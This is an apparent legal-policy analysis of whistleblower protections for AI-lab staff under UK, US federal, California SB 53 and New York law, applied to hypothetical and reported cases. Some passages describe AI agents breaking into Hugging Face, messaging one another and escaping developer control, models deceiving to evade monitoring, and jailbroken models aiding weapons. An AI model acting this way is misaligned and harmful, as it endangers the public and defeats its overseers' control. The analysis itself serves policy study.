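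Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who discloses information tending to show that the health or safety of "any individual" has been, is being or "is likely to be endangered". The danger need not be substantial or specific, and danger to one person is enough, but the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

The difficulty is the word "likely". In *Kraus v Penna plc*, a consultant had warned a company that its redundancy plans could breach employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" meant probable, or more probable than not, so a mere possibility was not enough. If the same meaning applies to danger, the law protects a worker who believes that scaffolding will probably injure one person, but not one who believes that a model has a one-in-ten chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, an expected toll of 1,000.

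*Kraus*, however, was about a legal duty, which a company either breaches or does not. Danger is different because people can be in danger without ever being hurt. The tenants of a building with faulty wiring are in danger today even if a fire this year is improbable. The Act's test is whether someone is likely to be *endangered*, which suggests that the worker must show that exposure to danger is probable, but not that injury is. On that reading, the one-in-ten model qualifies. But almost every product exposes somebody to a slight risk, so "endangered" would then need a lower limit, which the Act does not supply.

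### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the House companion, H.R.3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who make reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. It does not cover disclosures to the press. Workers who proved retaliation would get their jobs back, double back pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force workers into arbitration first.

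The employee's report must concern either an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. This definition is broad, because the employee does not have to show that a theft is probable or that the stolen model would hurt anyone. "Emerging" technology means a system at or above what people generally consider the state of the art when the lapse occurs, so the definition keeps up with the field without yearly amendments. It also means that leaving a model unsecured no longer counts as a vulnerability once competitors have overtaken that model.

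An AI violation can take two forms. One is any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. The other, the danger-based test, is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This test takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the 1989 Act and adds national security, so it can cover harms such as espionage that do not fit easily under health or safety.

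In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider the danger test the most important part of the bill. They illustrate it with a hypothetical much like Case A, except that the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute to charge the company under, but before one it is highly uncertain that the company has broken any law. Bullock and Arnold compare this uncertainty with the case of Napster, a file-sharing service that opened in 1999. Courts took until 2005 to settle whether services of that type were legal.

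They also accept that the bill would probably not protect employees who report fears of "highly speculative future harms", but see this as a trade-off, because a wider law might let a disgruntled employee hand over trade secrets while claiming to give a warning. That concern is reasonable, but the bill already addresses much of it by limiting who can receive a disclosure. It does not protect an engineer who sends files to a competitor, however serious the danger.

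### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The 1989 Act requires only a danger, while the AI bill also requires that the company failed to respond to it appropriately. In July 2026 two groups that work on AI risk and whistleblowing, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), proposed deleting the added requirement. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call it unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They object that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is. The company could point to any measure it had taken, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection. Courts would need years to settle the meaning, and the earliest whistleblowers would have to come forward without knowing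 whether they were protected.

The double burden is a little lighter than they suggest. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee *reasonably believes* to be an AI violation, so the employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But a junior engineer who knows a test result thoroughly may know nothing about what senior managers decided to do with it. Even with good reason to believe in the danger, the engineer would then have no grounds for believing that the response was inadequate.

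The wording causes the most trouble for the earliest warnings. Suppose a tester finds on Monday that a model gives useful instructions for a weapon, and tells a manager that afternoon. The company has not failed to respond, because it has had no time to. If the manager dismisses the tester on Tuesday, the company can argue that the Monday report described a danger but no violation. A court might avoid this result by analogy to *Chambers*, in which the Federal Circuit noted that government employees may report a violation of law that they reasonably believe to be imminent. An AI tester could claim to have foreseen an imminent failure to respond, but that claim would be awkward to make before the manager had had time to consider the report.

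Staff at AI developers write about dangerous capabilities every week as part of their jobs, so without the extra words or some other filter, almost every evaluation report might count as a protected disclosure. If the company later dismissed a report's author, one element of a retaliation claim would already be in place. The extra words also give companies a reason to record how they dealt with each warning. But even without the filter, the employee would still have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, so a company that dismissed a tester for unrelated reasons could defend itself. As drafted, the phrase makes the employee's protection depend on the company's conduct, which a manager cannot judge impartially and an employee often cannot see. A legislature that wanted to keep the idea could instead give the company a defense if it proves that it dealt with the danger properly.

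### Other amendments and a competing draft

The bill had not become law by November 2026. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee responsible. But Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, showed no action since the day the bill was introduced, when the Senate referred it to that committee.

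Gitau and colleagues propose several other changes to the bill while Congress considers it. They would cover breaches of state AI laws, since states are legislating faster than Congress, and protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful. They would also extend the bill to outside evaluators. A researcher at a body such as METR may test a developer's unreleased model under a partnership agreement, without being the developer's employee or paid contractor. The bill's current definition of a covered individual would probably exclude that researcher, although few people are better placed to see that a company has reported its results selectively.

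Other amendments would require courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the company showed otherwise. Companies that retaliated would pay up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. Employees could go public if other channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. These changes would make protection more valuable to employees who have it, but only deleting "failure to appropriately respond" would change which dangers they may report.

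In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its Section 113 copies much of the whistleblower bill but defines an AI violation as a violation of federal law only. It leaves out security vulnerabilities and has no danger test of its own, although Obernolte had sponsored the House version of the whistleblower bill, which includes both.

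Section 113 refers to danger indirectly, by protecting "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal civil service code, one of which contains the 1989 wording on substantial and specific danger. Those paragraphs concern government employees and applicants. A court could read the draft as protecting private workers who make the same kinds of disclosures, or it could decide that only a government employee can make a disclosure "under" those paragraphs.

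The first reading seems closer to the purpose of a section on AI whistleblowers, since the cross-reference would otherwise add very little for them. It would also make the law broader than S.1792. Employees could report a danger without showing any failure to respond to it, and they could also report gross mismanagement or abuse of authority, categories that Congress wrote with public agencies in mind. On the second reading, the draft would not protect an engineer who couldn't cite a violation of federal law. Legislators could remove the doubt by writing the danger test into the definition.

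The draft would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It exempts generally applicable state laws, so the New York and Illinois whistleblower statutes should survive. California's SB 53, which protects reports of catastrophic danger and of violations of the act itself, is at greater risk because it is specific to AI.

### The danger test in Cases A to D

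In Case A, an engineer reports that a jailbroken model gives extremely effective help with a biological weapon. This engineer is in much the same position as the reactor engineer, because the report identifies a particular system, a defect in its safeguards and a route from the defect to mass death. An attack needs a malicious person, but the release makes the model available to such people, and the company's lawyers would have trouble calling that improbable. The company also failed to respond, because it released the model knowing the result. The variant involving explosives should also meet the test, since "substantial" does not mean catastrophic and the route to injury is shorter.

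The outcome is much less certain in the realistic version of Case A. If tests merely fail to rule out that a model would help a novice, the employee is reporting a gap in knowledge, and a court could treat the report like Chambers's prediction about the monuments. If the company has added a filter, the employee also needs a reason to think the filter will fail. A record showing that testers got past it in an afternoon would probably be enough, but a general distrust of filters would not.

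Case B involves real harm. By 20 July OpenAI had evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a report on that day would have described a past event with a known cause. But the successful disclosures in the *Chambers* line of cases concerned injury, illness and crime in public places. A break-in at a software platform is hard to call a danger to public health or safety unless the employee also predicts that the agents might attack a hospital or a power company next. The AI bill's reference to national security might help if the agents had reached sensitive systems. Its definition of a security vulnerability fits poorly, because it covers people acquiring AI technology, and here the AI gained access to other people's computers. The bill's protection for reports of federal violations would probably serve this employee better, since federal statutes prohibit hacking.

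An employee who noticed in June that the agents were leaving one another messages would have had a weaker claim because the messages, like the 12-hour shifts, might lead to harm but had not yet caused any. The claim would be stronger if the employee had also found a hole in the test environment and seen agents probing it.

The test suits Case C better than might be expected. Psychological illness is a matter of public health, the harm to users is under way, and the managers who heard about it changed nothing. The company would dispute whether the chatbot caused the illness, but Chambers did not have to prove that fewer patrols caused more accidents. The court asked whether her belief was reasonable, and relied on her expertise and on her supervisor's concession that staffing could affect safety. In Britain the employee could say that individuals' health "is being" endangered and avoid the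 argument about "likely". An employee with chatbot records may have a stronger claim than one who fears an epidemic, because the test is easier to meet for harm that has begun than for larger harm that may come.

In Case D, a complaint that testing was "rushed" would probably fail on its own. Chambers' statement about 12-hour shifts is a close parallel, since tired officers and hurried testers are both more likely to make mistakes, and the Board ruled against her on that statement because she could not name a mistake. Johnston also complained about a process, but she got further because she explained in detail what could go wrong when unqualified people manage the safety of nuclear transport. The GPT-4o testers would likewise have needed to name a dangerous capability that the missing tests would have checked for and give a reason to suspect that the model had it. Under S.1792 they would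 also face the objection that a company cannot fail to respond to a danger that nobody has identified. The less testing a company allows, the fewer such dangers its staff will find to report, so employees with this complaint need a law based on what the company had undertaken to do.

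## Catastrophic risk thresholds in California law

Judges and officials applying the federal danger test decided case by case how serious a danger had to be. California's legislature tried to settle part of that question in advance by putting numbers in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The law protects certain employees of frontier developers who warn of a "catastrophic risk", which it defines by a number of casualties or a sum of property damage. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It had passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

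SB 53 defines its main terms twice. In the Business and Professions Code, the rules on what companies must publish and report cover *frontier models*, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. The whistleblower rules in the Labor Code refer to *foundation models*, which are general-purpose models of any size. They can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who warns about one of its smaller models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, pointed this out at its last committee hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

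### The parts of the definition

Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a foundation model will "materially contribute" to harm on a large scale, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the section.

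A harm is **foreseeable** if the developer could have anticipated it, and an internal test result will often show that it could have. A risk is **material**, roughly, if it is large enough to matter. The legislature set no percentage for materiality.

A model can **materially contribute** to harm without being the only cause, or even the main one. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the main cause of the deaths that follow, but a model he used to learn how to make it may have contributed materially.

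California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so an accident with 10 deaths and 45 serious injuries appears to qualify. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. If a model broke into a bank, the money it stole would count towards the $1 billion, but the drop in the bank's share price would not.

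LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that one model might threaten hundreds of lives in different ways and at different times, and that those deaths might not arise from a single incident. A power grid failure that kills 60 people is one incident, but the deaths of 60 patients over a year after following a chatbot's bad medical advice are probably 60 incidents.

**Listed conduct.** The model must do at least one of the following:

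- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that this list does not cover a cyberattack directed by a person, whatever its scale. It therefore covers a model that helps someone make nerve gas, but not one that helps someone shut down every hospital computer in the state. The comparison with human crimes is also hard to apply, because murder and theft depend on the offender's intent, and a court would have to decide what it means for a model to intend a killing. If a model ran a chemical plant badly and 60 workers died, its conduct might not fall under anything on the list.

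A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion follows advice to legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, measured against earlier technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), contrasts a search engine, which can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The exclusion is narrower than the version of marginal risk that some developers use. A developer cannot qualify for it by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer, because that model is also a foundation model.

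The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the atomic bomb tests that killed people in Nevada were also lawful federal activity. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little to the main definition.

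### Critical safety incidents and covered employees

Only a "covered employee" can use the protection for catastrophic risk. The Labor Code defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so the scope of the protection depends on another definition. A *critical safety incident* is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death, injury or property loss;
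- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

Three of the four items on the list require actual harm, but the whistleblower rules use the list to determine which employees the law covers. A covered employee can report a danger before any harm occurs, because the law protects reports about risks. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated the bill's late amendments, misread the list when it concluded from the harm requirement that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt.

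It is harder to tell who is covered. LawAI thinks the definition could cover a large share of a laboratory's staff, because anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of model weights. It could also cover only the safety team, or only the members of that team who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that courts may have to decide.

The law requires a frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. An engineer who has acknowledged an individual notice has good evidence that the company considered the job covered. A company that prefers to avoid indicating which jobs are covered can post a workplace notice instead.

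SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, outside evaluators, or a product engineer who sees an alarming result in another team's work. Employees without this protection can still use section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, to report a breach of SB 53, but not to report a danger that breaks no law. An employee also may not know whether their employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations, although Anthropic had already written to the legislature as a company the bill would govern.

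### The second danger test in section 1107.1

Under Section 1107.1, in the text published by FindLaw, an employee who reports a danger is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk. A reasonable belief that a catastrophic risk exists is not enough. Employees can also be protected for reporting a violation of SB 53 itself.

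The word "substantial" adds almost nothing to the danger requirement, because a danger that threatens more than 50 lives is already substantial in any ordinary sense. "Specific" may add a great deal, because in *Chambers*, the case of the Park Police chief, the Federal Circuit judged whether a danger was specific by its likelihood and timing. A California court does not have to follow a federal court's reading of a federal statute, but courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect, and this reading would give "specific" one. Under this reading, the employee would have to show a material risk of catastrophe and also that the catastrophe was fairly likely or fairly near.

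A court could instead treat the phrase as a summary of what a catastrophic risk is. Even then, the reference to "public health or safety" would matter. A model that might quietly steal $2 billion from investment funds poses a catastrophic risk under section 1107, because the section lists theft and the sum is large enough, but it is doubtful that such a model endangers public health or safety.

Section 1107.1 also limits who may receive the report: the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". California's Office of Emergency Services, to which companies must report critical safety incidents, is not on the list. Section 1107.1 would therefore not protect an employee who warned that office about a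 danger, though section 1102.5 would protect a report of a violation to any government agency.

The procedure favours employees who qualify. The contributing-factor test and the employer's heavier burden of proof apply as they do elsewhere in California law. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing it would deter other covered employees from asserting their rights. Large frontier developers (over $500 million in annual revenue) must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports with directors every quarter. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports, which should give some idea of how staff use the law.

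### What the number leaves open

The definition sets a number for the severity of a risk, which must exceed 50 casualties, but not for its probability. The probability must be "material", which could mean almost anything. Some invented examples show the effect, assuming that the other parts of the definition are met. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number of deaths.

| Chance of the incident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Catastrophic risk under section 1107? |
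|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | No |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | No |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | Almost certainly |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | Only if 1% is material |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 | Only if 0.01% is material |

The expected number of deaths does not predict whether a risk qualifies as catastrophic. The 90% chance of 40 deaths never qualifies, while the 1% chance of 2,000 deaths may, although the expected toll is 36 deaths in the first case and 20 in the second. If a court held that any probability of at least 1% is material, a 1% chance of 51 deaths would be a catastrophic risk, with an expected toll of about half a death, but the certain death of 50 people would not.

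A court could avoid the oddest of these results by letting the meaning of "material" vary with the size of the harm. A 1% chance might then be material when 2,000 lives are at stake but not when 51 are. This is close to how engineers think about risk, but it would make the test less predictable, because employees would have to guess how much a larger harm lowers the required probability.

The reasonable cause requirement protects an employee who sensibly estimates the chance of disaster at 1% and turns out to be wrong, but it does not establish whether a 1% chance is enough to meet the threshold. The manager and the company's lawyer face the same uncertainty when they read the estimate.

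The upper half of the table also makes the threshold look harsher than it would often be, because nobody can forecast an exact death toll. A tester might think that there is a 10% chance of an attack in the next year and that, if one happens, there is a 30% chance that it will kill more than 50 people. The probability under section 1107 is then 30% of 10%, or 3%. Even if the most likely toll is 40, the tester can rely on the chance of a worse outcome. LawAI is right that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths isn't bad enough to report, but estimates of the toll from pathogens or attacks on a power grid vary so much that few honest forecasts would stay below 50. The threshold excludes more risks where each accident is small by nature, such as those from a model that controls a single vehicle or advises a single patient.

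### From "critical harm" to 50 people

The threshold comes from a broader bill that Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk or could enable "critical harm", and employees could have reported breaches to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General. Releasing a sufficiently dangerous model would have been illegal under that bill, so a test based on legal violations would have protected the employee in Case A. SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases, so the legislature had to write a separate danger test to protect warnings about danger.

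Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He then appointed an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. The group noted that a company might release a model without following its own safety policy and still break no law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblower reports on a broader range of subjects.

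The version the legislature was considering a month later was broad in most respects. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of that version, explains that its high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations", but any employee of a large developer could have reported one. Amendments in early September introduced most of the differences between that version and the final law.

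| | July 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Grouping of harm | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists in one | Model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
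| What the employee must reasonably believe | The developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk | They pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Who may report danger | Any employee; developers could not use contracts to silence outside evaluators | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

The final law is clearly broader than the earlier version only in its casualty threshold. That change helps an employee with evidence of a risk to 70 people, but only if the employee holds a covered job and the risk takes one of the listed forms. Deleting the words "or assist" excluded every cyberattack in which a criminal uses a model as a tool.

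According to the September committee analysis, the bill was narrowed to address its opponents' concerns, and the changes included the removal of contractors. Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the amendments with interested groups and the governor's administration. When the San Francisco Public Press asked him about the reasons for the late changes, he said he could not recall them, and a spokesperson later declined to name the people involved.

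The fullest public explanation came from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly. He also said the frontier laboratories had legitimate worries about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. These concerns are a reason to limit who may receive a report, since a report to the Attorney General exposes far less than a leak to a newspaper. They are a weaker reason to exclude most of the staff, because SB 53 protects no one who goes to the press and exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

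### The dispute over a narrow test

Business groups wanted a clearer threshold than the legislature adopted. In a joint letter quoted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called for a "brightline threshold" for the activity covered. They argued that researchers often disagree about which experiments are risky, and that "specific and substantial danger" is subjective even with the definition of catastrophic risk. They preferred existing law but overstated its coverage, saying that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report dangers to public health or safety. The act protects people who report fraud and breaches of securities rules.

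Anthropic supported the bill and approved of its focus on the companies that develop the most powerful systems. A narrow test benefits such a company because its managers know that complaints about copyright, biased answers or ordinary software faults cannot become protected disclosures under section 1107.1, however strongly the employee feels. It also means that no one has to argue about whether 40 deaths, or 400, are "substantial".

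Critics reply that the drawbacks outweigh those advantages. LawAI considers the threshold high and difficult to calculate, especially for new and probabilistic risks, and fears it will discourage people from speaking up. Luskin calls the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects companies to exploit each qualification in court. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that those laws protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. Its comparison is sound on who may report and what they may report, but not on whether harm must occur before they can report it.

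In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer the danger test in New York's general law. If legislators insist on a threshold, Ganz and Koch would accept SB 53's figures but drop its list of three kinds of conduct. Dropping the list would restore protection for a warning about a cyberattack by a human user, but the single-incident rule would remain unless legislators dropped that too.

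The business groups and LawAI want opposite reforms, but they agree that people will struggle to tell which risks qualify. This is because the numerical threshold only settles how severe the harm must be, which would rarely be disputed. No court would have held that 2,000 deaths were insubstantial. An employee and a manager are much more likely to disagree about whether the deaths will happen, and on that question SB 53 uses only the words "foreseeable", "material" and "specific", which are no more exact than the federal wording.

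The threshold is easier to defend in the other half of SB 53, where the same definition decides which risks a large developer must assess and describe in its published safety framework. Failing to do so carries penalties of up to $1 million. A company needs to know in advance which risks it must study, and studying every possible harm would be expensive. Protecting an employee who warns about 40 deaths is a much smaller burden, because the company only has to refrain from punishing that employee. The legislature could have used the narrow definition for companies' duties and a wider one for whistleblowers.

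### The threshold in Cases A to D

Case A fits SB 53 well. A model that gives extremely effective help with a biological weapon is almost certainly giving expert-level assistance, and a single release of a pathogen could kill far more than 50 people. An employee who tests for such abilities should be a covered employee. The company's best argument would be that the same information is in textbooks. The September analysis describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also produced protocols for making them and helped to locate DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Instructions assembled for a beginner are arguably not "substantially similar" to facts spread across many publications, even though each fact may have been public.

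When tests merely fail to rule out such help, the outcome depends on whether the risk is "material". A company's own publications may support the employee's case. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. After writing that, the company would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable, but it could still argue that its safeguards had made the risk immaterial.

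The explosives variant of Case A does not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, even if the attack would kill 500 people, because conventional explosives are not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and a human being carries out the attack. An employee who reported it would probably be protected under the federal wording. If the company lied about its tests, the employee might have a claim based on the lie.

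In Case B, the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful supervision, and escaped their developer's control. This conduct matches two items on the list, but the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. An employee who reported the break-in on 20 July would have had to argue that the same agents, or the next version, might do something far worse. That would have been a serious argument, because some 700 agents took part and a week passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in. But it would also have been a prediction, and the word "specific" may exclude predictions that do not name a target or a route to mass harm. The employee who noticed the agents' messages in June would have had even less evidence.

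Under the July text, a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property" was a critical safety incident even if no one was injured, so the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems might have been enough. Under the final definition, the loss of control must cause death or bodily injury, so the break-in could qualify only as deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Case C, the chatbot that fosters dependence and delusions, meets almost none of the elements. Emotional harm is not on the list of conduct, and each user's illness is a separate event, so the number of victims makes no difference. The staff who read conversation records may also have no responsibility for critical safety incidents. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves and said that this "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions.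 Under the final wording, it almost certainly does not. The federal danger test gives the opposite result for Case C.

In Case D, testers who think their company rushed the testing of GPT-4o fail because they cannot say which of the three listed things the model might do, or how many people it might harm. The Labor Code covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, so GPT-4o itself need not have exceeded 10^26 operations. The testers would have a stronger claim if they could show that the company had departed from its published framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow.

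### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill had its own protections for employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 for each violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill's sponsors resisted, and the version she signed in December kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability. The signed act's definition of catastrophic harm is still probably close to California's.

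California's thresholds matter less to a whistleblower in New York. The Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees. That law, Labor Law section 740, uses a test of substantial and specific danger. It has no minimum number of deaths, no list of covered conduct and no requirement that the employee work on safety. Suppose a developer has an engineer in each state, and both report a 90% chance that a model will cause an accident killing 40 people, but neither can point to a broken law. The New York engineer has a strong claim to protection, while the California engineer has none under section 1107.1.

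## Breaking the law or a published safety commitment

The California engineer who expects 40 deaths doesn't meet SB 53's threshold for danger, but can still gain protection by showing that the company has broken a rule. A test based on violations doesn't need a definition of "unsafe", but it does need an existing rule, and few statutes say how a developer should handle a dangerous model. SB 53 therefore requires the largest developers to write their own safety commitments and follow them.

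### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, assesses risk thresholds and applies mitigations. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

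The developer must then follow its framework, so ignoring it now breaches a state statute. Only the Attorney General can sue over the breach.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest and reasonable mistake in a safety report is therefore not a violation, even if an employee can prove that the report was wrong.

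Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of these duties, even an accountant who learns that the company skipped a test its framework promised. LawAI points out that employees can for the first time correct a company's public statements about its frontier safety framework, provided they go to government authorities rather than the press. They can also report that the company failed to publish the required transparency report before releasing a new model, or failed to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. The company must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

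However, only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework, and in January 2026 LawAI identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to be one.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A dispute over OpenAI's framework soon showed how much can depend on the wording of a promise. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company wrote in the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that this was the first model it had treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

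The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against *misalignment* that its framework requires for a model with High cyber capability, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only if the model also has *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

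The disputed text is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and several passages bear on it.

| Passage | What it provides | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Risks of High cyber capability | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could get around OpenAI's technical controls | OpenAI's |
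| General rule for High models | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the "associated risk" before deployment | OpenAI's, if the risk arises only with autonomy |
| Response to long-range autonomy | A safeguards report on misalignment if the model is High in any tracked category | Either, since the passage may assume that the model is already autonomous |
| Ways to show protection against a misaligned model | The company may argue that the model cannot act autonomously | The Midas Project's, since lack of autonomy is then part of the required argument and not an exemption from it |

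The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, because the column that lists the requirements contains no condition about autonomy. But OpenAI can still argue for its reading, because the framework requires safeguards to reduce particular risks and describes this risk as arising together with autonomy. The requirement also applies to large-scale use inside the company, so the public release alone would not have triggered it.

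OpenAI conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards were needed whatever the model's autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what OpenAI had done than about what it had promised. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

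Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on the judgement of its internal experts and on substitutes such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. In the same system card, it reported that the model had completed 80% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, against 53% for its predecessor, and said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the lack of autonomy, since a less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

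So if a promise depends on a judgement about the model, a violation-based test can lead back to the expert disagreements it was meant to avoid. An OpenAI employee who had reported the missing safeguards would still have had a reasonable argument for protection, because the company had admitted that its text could give a reader the impression that the safeguards were required.

### Which document does the law enforce?

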